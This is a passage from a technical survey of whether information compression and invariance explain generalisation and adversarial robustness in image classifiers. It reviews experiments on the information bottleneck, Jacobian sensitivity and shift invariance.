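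Other measures do not fully solve the problem. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) replaces $I(x;z)$ with the entropy $H(z)$, but the two are equal in a deterministic network. Amjad and Geiger consider measuring only the information in the final decision. This is finite, at most $\log_2 10$ bits for ten classes, but $z_1$ and $z_2$ would still score the same. They suggest that penalising a lack of robustness directly may work better than repairing the objective.

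The remaining reply is to add noise to the network itself. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the usual method, which encodes each picture as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution and replaces $I(x;z)$ with an upper bound that gradient descent can minimise. The information is then finite and depends on how far apart the representations are. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to both features in the invented example, the large one still reveals the label almost perfectly, but the small one carries only about 0.007 bits of information about it, so a sufficient representation would have to use the large feature.

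This falls short of adversarial robustness for two reasons. First, if the noise is added at a hidden layer, the earlier layers can avoid the penalty by multiplying the small feature by 1,000 beforehand, unless something limits their weights. Second, random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial perturbation. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, averaging the weak features works well despite heavy noise in each of them but fails under a small coordinated shift.

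## Experiments on compression and robustness

Achille and Soatto proved that a minimal representation is invariant to nuisances, but their proof does not show that training produces one. Some researchers have tested whether it does by estimating how much information about the input each layer keeps as training proceeds. Others have added a penalty on this information to the loss and then attacked the trained networks, which tests more directly whether compression brings robustness.

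### Two phases of training

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) used binned activations to estimate how much information each layer of a network carries about the input, $I(z;x)$, and about the label, $I(z;y)$, during training. In their plots, both quantities rise quickly at first, while the network learns to fit the labels. $I(z;x)$ then falls in a much slower phase.

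Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the slow phase to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which computes each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, different batches give similar gradients, so the average gradient is much larger than the standard deviation across batches. In the run they plotted, the gradients became mostly noise after about 350 epochs (passes through the training set), and the weights then moved randomly among settings that fitted the training data about equally well. They argued that this random movement removes information about the input, which helps explain why deep networks generalise.

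In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested three claims: that training always has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression. They concluded that none of these claims holds in general.

The first claim depends on the activation function. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Saxe and colleagues trained the same network with tanh and then with ReLU. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* reports that the information in the ReLU layers seemed to rise throughout training. It fell only in the last layer, which used a sigmoid, a function that also levels off at both ends. A network trained on MNIST behaved the same way.

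A single neuron shows how binning can produce this difference. Suppose its input $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The neuron multiplies $x$ by a weight $w$ and applies the activation function, and the output is then sorted into bins of width 0.2.

| Weight $w$ | Binned information, tanh | Binned information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 bits | 0.0 bits |
| 1 | 3.0 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 100 | 1.1 bits | 5.5 bits |

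The tanh neuron always maps different inputs to different outputs, so it never loses information. Its binned information still rises and then falls as the weight grows, which looks like a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. The fall occurs because nearly all the outputs fall into the two end bins at large weights. The ReLU neuron does lose information, because it maps every negative input to zero, but it loses the same amount at all three weights, and its binned information only rises as the weight grows.

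Saxe and colleagues also found no evident causal connection between compression and generalisation, since networks that did not compress could still generalise well. They then used the full training set at every step instead of random batches, and the tanh networks still compressed, even though this change removed the randomness that was supposed to cause the compression.

One of their results gives more support to the idea that good networks discard what they do not need. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. This loss happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase. Measuring $I(z;x)$ alone would not reveal it, because a layer can gain relevant bits faster than it loses irrelevant ones.

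Later measurements differ on whether the hidden layers compress. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses quantised networks, whose activations take only finitely many values, so the mutual information can be computed exactly without choosing bins. Only the last hidden layer compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU, although the output layer went through both phases with either activation function. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, instead used estimators that adapt to the range of the activations. They also found compression with activation functions that do not saturate, but the results varied widely between networks with different random initial weights.

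The studies agree most about compression in the last layer, where it is also least surprising. As a classifier becomes certain of its answers, its output for each picture approaches one of ten patterns, which can carry at most 3.3 bits of information. Compression in this layer may therefore reflect little more than successful fitting. Chelombiev and colleagues found that only last-layer compression correlated positively with generalisation. They also found that an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small, increased compression and prevented overfitting. The penalty could therefore make compression and generalisation correlate even if neither caused the other.

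### A network that keeps everything until the end

An invertible network gives a cleaner test, because nobody has to estimate how much information it keeps. The best-known example is i-RevNet, which Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon introduced in 2018. Each of its blocks splits the representation into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$(a,\, b) \;\longmapsto\; (b,\; a + F(b)),$$

where $F$ can be any small network. Given the result, one can read off $b$, compute $F(b)$ again and subtract it to recover $a$. This works even if $F$ itself discards information. To shrink a picture's height and width, the network rearranges its values into more channels instead of dropping or averaging them. For the frog, every layer must therefore hold at least 3,072 numbers.

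i-RevNet can lose information only in its final projection onto the class scores, yet it classifies ImageNet competitively with ordinary networks. A deep network therefore does not have to compress its hidden layers in order to generalise. It may still have to discard information at the output, because a choice among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has at most about 10 bits and so leaves out almost everything about the picture. The hidden layers apparently rearrange the information so that the final projection can pick out the class. The result concerns only generalisation, and an invertible network can still be very sensitive to small changes in its input.

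### Building a bottleneck into the loss

Even if ordinary training does not compress, one can force it to. The usual method is the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of $z$, then draws $z$ from that Gaussian distribution, $p(z \mid x)$. A decoder $q(y \mid z)$ predicts the label. Training minimises

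$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $q(z)$ is a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is never negative. On average, it equals the true information plus an excess:

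$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big)\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,q(z)\big).$$

Minimising the left-hand side therefore puts a ceiling on $I(x;z)$.

The ceiling can be well above the true value. Suppose $z$ has one coordinate with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 2 for every frog and −2 for every bird. The penalty is $\tfrac12 \times 2^2 = 2$ in natural units, or about 2.9 bits. But $z$ depends on the picture only through its class, so it cannot hold more than 1 bit of information about the picture.

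The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) of Fischer and Alemi (2020) removes this excess by replacing $q(z)$ with a separate Gaussian for each class, centred on a learned point $\mu_y$. All the standard deviations are 1, so if the encoder's mean for picture $x$ is $\mu(x)$, the penalty becomes

$$\tfrac12\, e^{-\rho}\, \|\mu(x) - \mu_y\|^2.$$

In the example, the two class centres can sit at 2 and −2 with zero penalty. CEB thus penalises only information that distinguishes inputs of the same class, such as one frog from another. Its penalty is an upper bound on $I(x;z \mid y)$, the number of nuisance bits in Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound. The penalty is weighted by $e^{-\rho}$, which is 0.05 at $\rho = 3$ and 0.37 at $\rho = 1$, so a smaller $\rho$ compresses more.

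Alemi and colleagues reported that VIB improved resistance to adversarial attacks. Fischer and Alemi later reported that CEB models could outperform adversarially trained ones under PGD attacks in both the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms, with no loss of standard accuracy. If this were right, it would be strong evidence for the common view, because the CEB models had never trained on adversarial images.

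### How far the robustness scores fell

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021), Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues trained their own VIB and CEB networks and attacked them more thoroughly. They used no adversarial training, and all their attacks were $\ell_\infty$ attacks with full access to the network.

On MNIST, the variational information bottleneck (VIB) networks had a bottleneck of 256 coordinates and an accuracy of at least 98% on clean digits. Under FGSM, a one-step attack, the best of them were much more robust than an ordinary network of the same structure. But with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, on which no classifier can do better than guess, with about 10% accuracy. The VIB networks' robust accuracy at that budget was above 10%, so the attack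 evidently missed changes that would have fooled them.

Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD repeatedly from different random starting points, with 40 steps and a budget of 0.2. Robust accuracy fell to zero as the number of restarts grew. At a budget of 0.1, enough restarts could push the VIB networks' robust accuracy below the ordinary network's. Such a strong dependence on restarts is a sign of gradient obfuscation.

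In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the bottleneck sat on top of an 18-layer residual network. Under 20-step PGD with a single start, even some undefended ordinary networks scored higher than the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The final evaluation used two versions of AutoAttack's PGD, each with 100 steps and 5 restarts, and a third attack that targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 10 restarts. Together, these attacks reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy to zero. The CEB networks' accuracy varied greatly with the random seed, and the best reached 15.8%, at $\rho = 2$ and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

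The loss of that best network was very flat in places around test images, which explains why gradient-based attacks made little progress. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of bottleneck models. They did not re-attack the networks from the earlier papers, so the exact size of the overestimate is unknown. They also left open whether bottlenecks help at all. A score of 15.8% is clearly better than zero, but they could not explain why other seeds did worse, and an imperfect attack may account for part of the difference.

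Results on two artificial tasks suggest that obfuscation is not the only problem. In one task, the sign of a large feature (magnitude up to 10) always gives the label, and the sign of a small feature (magnitude up to 1) gives it 90% of the time. A classifier needs only one bit from the large feature, but a trained VIB classifier also relied on the small feature, and changing the small feature by 1 was enough to fool it. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the approximate objective or the training method.

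The other task comes from Tsipras and colleagues, here with 100 weak features of mean 0.3 and a strong feature that is right 95% of the time. Korshunova and colleagues expected compression to favour the strong feature. The VIB classifier did look more robust, but oddly only when its predictions were averaged over random draws of $z$. The objective gives no reason to expect robustness in this task. The sign of the strong feature and the sign of the weak features' average each take 1 bit to encode, but the first leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the label and the second only about 0.015. A bottleneck that works as intended should therefore encode the weak features, which an attacker can easily reverse.

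The objective also constrains the encoder only on pictures from the data distribution, and an attacked picture usually lies outside that distribution. Cemgil and colleagues, whom Korshunova and colleagues cite, give this reason for the fragility of $\beta$-VAE and argue that the encoder must also be smooth. $\beta$-VAE is a related model that reconstructs pictures instead of classifying them.

### What adversarial training does to information

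Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, ran the test in reverse: they trained networks to be robust and asked whether those networks held less information. Their main measure is Fisher information, which describes how easily one can tell two nearly identical pictures apart from their noisy representations. If the representation is $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$, it is the matrix

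$$F = \frac{J^\top J}{\sigma^2}.$$

Unlike mutual information, the Fisher information depends on distance. Dividing $f(x)$ by 1,000 while the noise stays the same makes the Fisher information a million times smaller.

By a standard approximation, a small change $\delta$ to the picture shifts the distribution of the representation by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F \delta$. The worst change of length $\varepsilon$ points along the direction of greatest sensitivity and produces a shift of $\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2 \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. Adversarial training that targets this worst change, as TRADES does, therefore penalises $\lambda$. Training with random noise of the same length penalises only the average eigenvalue. If a network is sensitive in only one of 3,072 directions, the noise penalty is 3,072 times weaker than the adversarial one.

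Terzi and colleagues also argue that adversarial training reduces "effective information", the information that would survive a suitable amount of noise in the weights. This step is less secure, because effective information depends on the determinant of $F$, the product of its eigenvalues, whereas the attack acts on the largest one. If training changed the eigenvalues from 100 and 0.01 to 10 and 1, the largest eigenvalue would fall tenfold but the product would rise from 1 to 10. They also derive the fall in Fisher information about the input but do not measure it. Their experiments instead measure how sensitive the loss is to noise in the weights. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, larger training budgets reduced this sensitivity, which indicates less information in the weights.

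Robust networks nevertheless seem to keep much of the information in a picture. If one adjusts random pixels until their representation in a robust network matches that of a photograph, the result looks much like the photograph, even for kinds of pictures the network never trained on. Terzi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the information a representation contains from the information the classifier can use under noise. To test this, they add the appropriate noise to the weights before reconstructing the picture, which shows roughly what the classifier can use. On CIFAR-10, these reconstructions suggest that the robust network associates green with frogs, so robust features are not necessarily good ones.

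If robust networks keep details that their own task does not need, those details should help with other tasks. Terzi and colleagues froze 50-layer residual networks after training and fitted only a linear classifier for each new dataset. Adversarial training used $\ell_2$ budgets of 1 on the CIFAR datasets and 3 on ImageNet.

| Trained on | New task | Robust network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
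| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 95.0% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 76.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | Bird species | 35.9% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | Dog breeds | 66.3% | 88.4% |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes. In general, the robust networks did better on tasks that looked very different from the original and worse on tasks close to it, such as classifying the dog photographs, which come from ImageNet. Terzi and colleagues measured only clean accuracy on the new tasks, so the table does not show whether the networks were robust on them.

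These results fit poorly with the claim that robust networks are robust because they discard unneeded information. Adversarial training makes the representation less sensitive to small changes, but a linear classifier can extract more information from it that is useful for unrelated tasks. Adversarial training also seems to remove some of the fine detail that distinguishes dog breeds, which is more like information the task needs than a nuisance.

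### Newer bottleneck methods

Recent work has changed how researchers measure information, separate relevant from irrelevant features, and combine bottlenecks with adversarial training. The evidence on robustness varies a lot in quality.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replace $I(x;z)$ with a measure based on synergy, the information that several inputs give only in combination. For $N$ input features $X^1, \dots, X^N$, they define it as

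$$\mathrm{Syn} = I(X;Y) - \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \big( I(X^{-i};Y) + I(X^i;Y) \big),$$

where $X^{-i}$ means all the features except the $i$-th. Take two fair bits. If $Y$ is 1 exactly when the bits differ, neither bit reveals anything alone, and the synergy is 1 bit. If $Y$ just copies the first bit, the synergy is 0. Their new complexity term, which replaces $I(x;z)$, is large when single features, or all the features but one, reveal a lot about the network's correct answers.

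With binned estimates, this term fell during training for all five activation functions that Westphal and colleagues tried, including ReLU, whereas the usual $I(x;z)$ fell only for tanh. The term also fell for residual networks of 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10, but with two other estimators, the curves for these networks had no interpretable pattern. The binned result is also doubtful because it uses only 5,000 pictures, each described by 50 numbers, with each number sorted into 30 bins. Nearly every picture then probably has a combination of bins to itself, so the estimate for all the features but one would be close to its maximum whatever the network had learned.

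Their adversarial experiment uses adversarial training as a diagnostic, not to propose a defence. They trained small tanh networks on MNIST, averaging the loss on clean digits and on digits altered by FGSM, with perturbation budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. The new complexity term stayed high at a budget of 1.0 and fell when training went well, while the usual term hardly differed between budgets. But a budget of 1.0 lets the attack overwrite every pixel, so the network mostly fails to learn. The experiment therefore shows that the new term can detect failed training, but because FGSM is only a one-step attack, it cannot show that the term tracks robustness.

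In *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026), "adversarial" refers to training networks against each other rather than to attacks on inputs. Two encoders split each input into task features and noise features. A discriminator learns to detect whether a pair of task and noise features comes from the same input or has been shuffled between inputs. The encoders are trained to prevent this, which pushes the two sets of features towards statistical independence. A second layer then searches the noise features for useful information that the first layer missed. The paper uses no attacked inputs in training or testing, so it bears only on generalisation.

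Separating out supposed noise seems to help when data are scarce, but can remove something useful when there are more data. With 100 CIFAR-10 training pictures, test accuracy was 23.3% for an ordinary residual network, 25.8% for VIB and 28.0% for the better version of the new method. With 1,000 pictures, the figures were 45.1%, 48.4% and 51.9%, but an earlier method designed to retain extra features reached 54.2%. When trained on 30 examples to predict the strength of concrete, the new method explained 53% of the variance, compared with 27% for VIB and 21% for an ordinary network. With 500 examples, the ordinary network was best, explaining 89% compared with 83% for the new method.

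The strongest attacks appear in work that adds an information bottleneck to adversarial training. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2023 method in which a smaller student network learns from an adversarially trained teacher. The student copies the teacher's class probabilities as a proxy for the bottleneck's prediction term, and the teacher's hidden features as a proxy for compression. The new version adds a second teacher trained only on clean images. The student trains on PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 and is tested against attacks as strong as AutoAttack.

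| Method on CIFAR-10 (all use adversarial training) | Uses a bottleneck idea | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | No | 83.4% | 47.8% |
| TRADES | No | 83.5% | 49.8% |
| InfoAT | Yes | 84.0% | 49.8% |
| HBaR | Yes | 85.1% | 49.8% |
| RSLAD, distillation from a robust teacher | No | 83.4% | 51.5% |
| Bottleneck distillation, one teacher | Yes | 83.6% | 51.8% |
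| Bottleneck distillation, two teachers | Yes | 84.0% | 51.9% |

These scores are far above the best CEB network's 15.8%, but adversarial training accounts for nearly all the difference. InfoAT and HBaR, which add bottleneck penalties to adversarial training, are no more robust than TRADES, though HBaR is somewhat more accurate on clean images. Distillation adds about two points, but RSLAD, which has no bottleneck, achieves most of that gain too. The bottleneck accounts for the remaining few tenths of a point, and the table does not report variation across random seeds. On CIFAR-100, the second teacher raised clean accuracy from 58.3% to 59.5% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.0% to 28.8%.

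It is also unclear whether these students compress anything. Takahashi and colleagues do not compute mutual information, and a student that copies its teacher's features will copy any nuisance information in them. They also report no student trained with the bottleneck terms but without adversarial training, so their results do not isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

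## Comparisons across many trained networks

The bottleneck experiments compared small groups of networks that differed in a chosen factor. A broader approach is to train or collect many networks, measure how much each one's output changes when its input changes, and correlate this sensitivity with test error. Four such studies, from 2018 to 2021, covered the fully connected and convolutional networks of their time. Their results differ on whether networks with lower test error are less sensitive, partly because they measure sensitivity in different ways.

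### The Jacobian norm in thousands of networks

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the width from 1 to 65,536 units and the depth from 2 to 65 layers, along with the activation function, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and initial weights. They then kept 2,160 networks with perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 with at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. Because these networks make almost no errors on their training data, their generalisation gap is practically the same as their test error.

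Their measure of sensitivity is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian $J$ of the class probabilities, averaged over test images. It describes the response to random noise. If $r$ is a small change with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value, the cross terms average to zero and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jr\|^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 = \sigma^2 \|J\|_F^2.$$

Networks with a smaller Jacobian norm had smaller generalisation gaps on all four datasets, which also included MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Novak and colleagues call the relationship strong, but show it only in scatter plots and give no correlation coefficient. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. Correct labels, data augmentation, ReLU activations and small training batches each reduced both the gap and the Jacobian norm. These pairs rule out network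 size as the explanation, but each setting could still affect the gap and the norm separately.

The result depends on where one measures the Jacobian. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured the Jacobian's norm along ellipses through pixel space. Some ellipses passed through three training digits, while others were random and almost certainly came near none. The norm dropped sharply near the training digits but stayed uniform along the random ellipses. It was also lower between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes. Trained networks are therefore much more stable near the data than elsewhere. This fits the bound of Sokolić and colleagues, which requires a small Jacobian only around the training images.

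The Jacobian norm is less reliable for predicting whether an individual test image is classified correctly. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. This happens because the network converts scores into probabilities. If the correct class has probability $p$, and the slopes of the scores vary little, the slope of that probability is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at both $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$. A confident network therefore has a small Jacobian whether it is right or wrong. Part of the overall correlation may arise because networks that generalise well are confident about most test images. In line with this, Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well.

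### Random noise and the scale of the scores

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, came to the opposite view about which output to use. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pixel values, averaged the resulting changes over the ten raw scores, and took the variance of this average over test images and noise. Call this variance $S$. For convolutional networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the correlation between $S$ and the test loss was 0.97. For a set of larger networks with test accuracies of up to 87%, it was 0.65, and measuring sensitivity on the probabilities instead made it worse:

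| Correlation with test loss | Raw scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Response to noise | 0.648 | 0.381 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.414 | 0.116 |

Their explanation splits the test loss into bias, the error of the average prediction over many training runs, and variance, the amount by which predictions differ between runs. If the training loss is near zero, they neglect the bias. If the weights are also independent with mean zero, the variance and the response to noise depend on the same products of squared weights, so they are proportional. For ten classes, this gives

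$$\text{test loss} \approx \sqrt{0.45\, S\, \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the mean squared pixel value and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the noise. Quadrupling $S$ should double the loss. Forouzesh and colleagues themselves call the approximation crude, and the weights of a trained network are certainly not independent.

It is also odd that $S$ predicts the loss, because $S$ is based on the average change over the ten scores. That average measures how much all the scores shift together, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. $S$ can therefore predict the loss only indirectly, when these common shifts grow along with changes in the differences between class scores.

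A bigger problem is that $S$ predicts the loss, which depends on the scale of the scores, whereas the share of wrong answers does not. Dividing all scores by 10 divides $S$ by 100 and changes the loss, but changes no answer. In small networks trained on part of MNIST, Forouzesh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.757 between $S$ and the share of wrong answers, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. They then applied temperature scaling, which rescales a network's scores so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. After that, $S$ was almost uncorrelated with the share of wrong answers (0.087), but its correlation with the loss was still 0.841.

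### Smooth deformations compared with noise

A ratio of two sensitivities avoids the scale problem, because multiplying the scores by a constant changes both equally. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compare the response to smooth deformations with the response to noise:

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{median}\,\|\Phi(\tau x) - \Phi(x)\|^2}{\operatorname{median}\,\|\Phi(x + \eta) - \Phi(x)\|^2}.$$

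Here $\tau$ is a random smooth deformation that typically moves points near the centre of the image by about one pixel. The noise $\eta$ has a random direction and the same $\ell_2$ length as the average change the deformations make to the pixel values. The medians are over test images and random draws. If $R$ is 1, the network reacts as strongly to a slightly deformed image of a frog as to an image of a frog with an equal amount of noise.

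Before training, $R$ was close to 1 for every architecture. Training reduced it to between about 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNet and EfficientNet, two modern architectures of the time, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In a fully connected network, it rose above 1. LeNet, an early convolutional network, reached only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets tested, so convolution and pooling alone do not produce relative stability. The modern networks needed around 1,000 training images before $R$ fell below 1, and $R$ kept falling with more images. Training on shifted or deformed copies made little difference.

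Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, test error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R}$, or 6% at $R = 0.1$ and 2% at $R = 0.01$. The logarithms of test error and $R$ had a correlation of 0.97. Petrini and colleagues also correlated test error with the numerator and denominator of $R$ separately, after dividing each by the typical squared difference between the outputs for two test images.

| Dataset | Response to deformation | Response to noise | Ratio $R$ |
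|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

The ratio predicts test error much better than the response to deformation does on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, only slightly better on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, and slightly worse on SVHN. The headline figure of 0.97 is therefore the most favourable of the five results.

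The negative correlations in the noise column mean that more accurate networks reacted more strongly to noise, the reverse of what Novak and colleagues found. The two studies differ in architecture and in how they normalise the output. Petrini and colleagues also kept each network at the epoch with the best validation accuracy instead of requiring it to fit the training set. It isn't clear which difference matters most.

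Petrini and colleagues explain their result with an artificial task in which the label depends on only one of many coordinates. Suppose two training points with different labels lie close together in that coordinate but far apart in the others. A network that ignores the other coordinates must change its output over a very short distance, so it becomes steep there. Because it ignores the other coordinates, it is equally steep along the whole boundary, which helps it classify new points. A network that uses the other coordinates can fit both points with a gentle slope, but in the wrong direction.

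If this account is right, invariance to nuisances can make a network both more accurate and more sensitive, and a lower $R$ need not indicate greater stability of any kind. For example, if the response to deformation stays at 0.5 while the response to noise rises from 5 to 50, $R$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The fitted formula then predicts that the error falls from 6% to 2%, although the network has become less stable to noise and no more stable to deformation.

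### Attacks on 18 ImageNet networks

None of these measurements involves an adversary. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet of 2012 to NASNet of 2017. They took 1,000 test images, left out those that a network already misclassified, and searched for the smallest change that made the network choose a randomly selected wrong class. The attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so the study compares how large a change each network needs before it fails. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the fitted relationship is

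$$\text{smallest change} = 0.062 + 0.029 \ln(\text{clean error}).$$

The formula gives a change of 0.038 for AlexNet, which has a clean error of 43.1%, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has an error of 17.3%.

The formula that implies this steep loss of robustness was fitted to only six of the 18 networks. These six form the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness. Along such a frontier, robustness falls as accuracy rises by definition, even if the two are unrelated across all 18 networks. Other comparisons in the study fit a trade-off less well. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the most vulnerable networks, whereas AlexNet, with 56.9%, was the most robust. Within the ResNet family, deeper networks were both more accurate and slightly more robust in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters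 more than size. Their data clearly show that robustness did not improve along with accuracy over five years, but they are weaker evidence that higher accuracy itself made networks less robust.

### Why average sensitivity can fall without any gain in robustness

The results of Novak and colleagues and of Su and colleagues are compatible, because noise tests sensitivity in a typical direction, while an attack uses the worst one. The singular values of the Jacobian measure how much the network stretches inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, but the worst case in the $\ell_2$ norm depends only on the largest. Suppose one network has ten singular values of 1, and another has one of 2 and the rest zero. The Frobenius norm is about 3.2 for the first network and 2 for the second, so the second reacts less to noise,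 but its worst-case sensitivity is twice as high.

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compares the singular values of several pretrained image networks. It finds that Barlow Twins is about equally sensitive in many directions, while CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE are sensitive mainly in a few, a difference that a single average would hide.

Higher confidence can also reduce measured sensitivity without moving the decision boundary. In the frog example, "frog" leads "bird" by 2 and the safe radius is 0.5. If these are the only two classes and the lead changes at its maximum rate of 4, the probability of "frog" is 0.88 and its slope is about 0.42. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the lead to 20 and reduces the slope to about 0.00000008, roughly five million times smaller. The safe radius is still 0.5, and every attack that worked before still works.

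### What else differs between the networks

Architecture is the most obvious confounder in these comparisons, because a better design may reduce both test error and $R$ without one causing the other. Training data can also affect both. In the study by Petrini and colleagues, an EfficientNet first trained on ImageNet had a lower $R$ and a lower error on CIFAR-10 than the same network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

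Training time matters because scores can keep growing after a network has fitted its training data. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tracked the path norm, a measure that combines the weights along every path from input to output, in a 50-layer residual network trained on Fashion-MNIST. With the Adam optimiser, the norm rose from about 0.01 to about 1 and was still rising after training accuracy had reached 100%. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, it slowly declined, although test error stayed on a similar scale. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 also changed the norm by several orders of magnitude with little effect on test error. Zhang and Louis suggest that growth in the scores is a plausible cause. They measured the weights rather than input sensitivity, but the same growth would inflate any sensitivity measured on raw scores.

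The scale of a network's scores can also distort attack results. Su and colleagues tried an attack that had to give the wrong class a score lead of 40, and it almost never succeeded against one of the most vulnerable MobileNets. They attribute this to the range of scores differing between networks, so they compare the size of the smallest successful change instead.

*Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) compares networks trained on CIFAR-10. It uses ten random seeds each for an 18-layer residual network and a small vision transformer, and five seeds for each of three kinds of adversarial training on the residual network. This can separate the effect of the seed on local sensitivity from that of the training method, but the comparison between architectures also reflects differences in their usual training recipes.

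*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 326 ImageNet models, including transformers. Hesse and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy under FGSM and PGD divided by clean accuracy, and reported very similar conclusions with AutoAttack. Adversarial training raised this ratio but significantly lowered clean accuracy. Training on a larger dataset raised clean accuracy but made transformers less robust to attack. Both results come from comparing matched groups of models, so they are more informative than a single trend line fitted across unrelated networks. Hesse and colleagues did not measure the Jacobian norm or relative stability, so it remains untested in their study whether the older correlations extend to transformers.

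## Experiments that make networks invariant to shifts and rotations

Researchers can study the effects of invariance directly by building or training a symmetry into a network and then attacking the network. Comparing finished networks reveals little about invariance itself because they differ in many other ways. Symmetries that preserve the label help networks generalise, but invariance to shifts or rotations makes networks easier to fool in some experiments and harder to fool in others.

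### How shift invariance can shrink the margin

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, start with a linear classifier, which gives a picture $x$ of $d$ pixels the score $w^\top x$, where $w$ has length 1. They require it to put every wrap-around shift of a training picture in the same class as the original. Over all $d$ shifts, each pixel value visits each position once, so the average score is

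$$\frac1d \sum_{s} w^\top x^{s} = \frac1d\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

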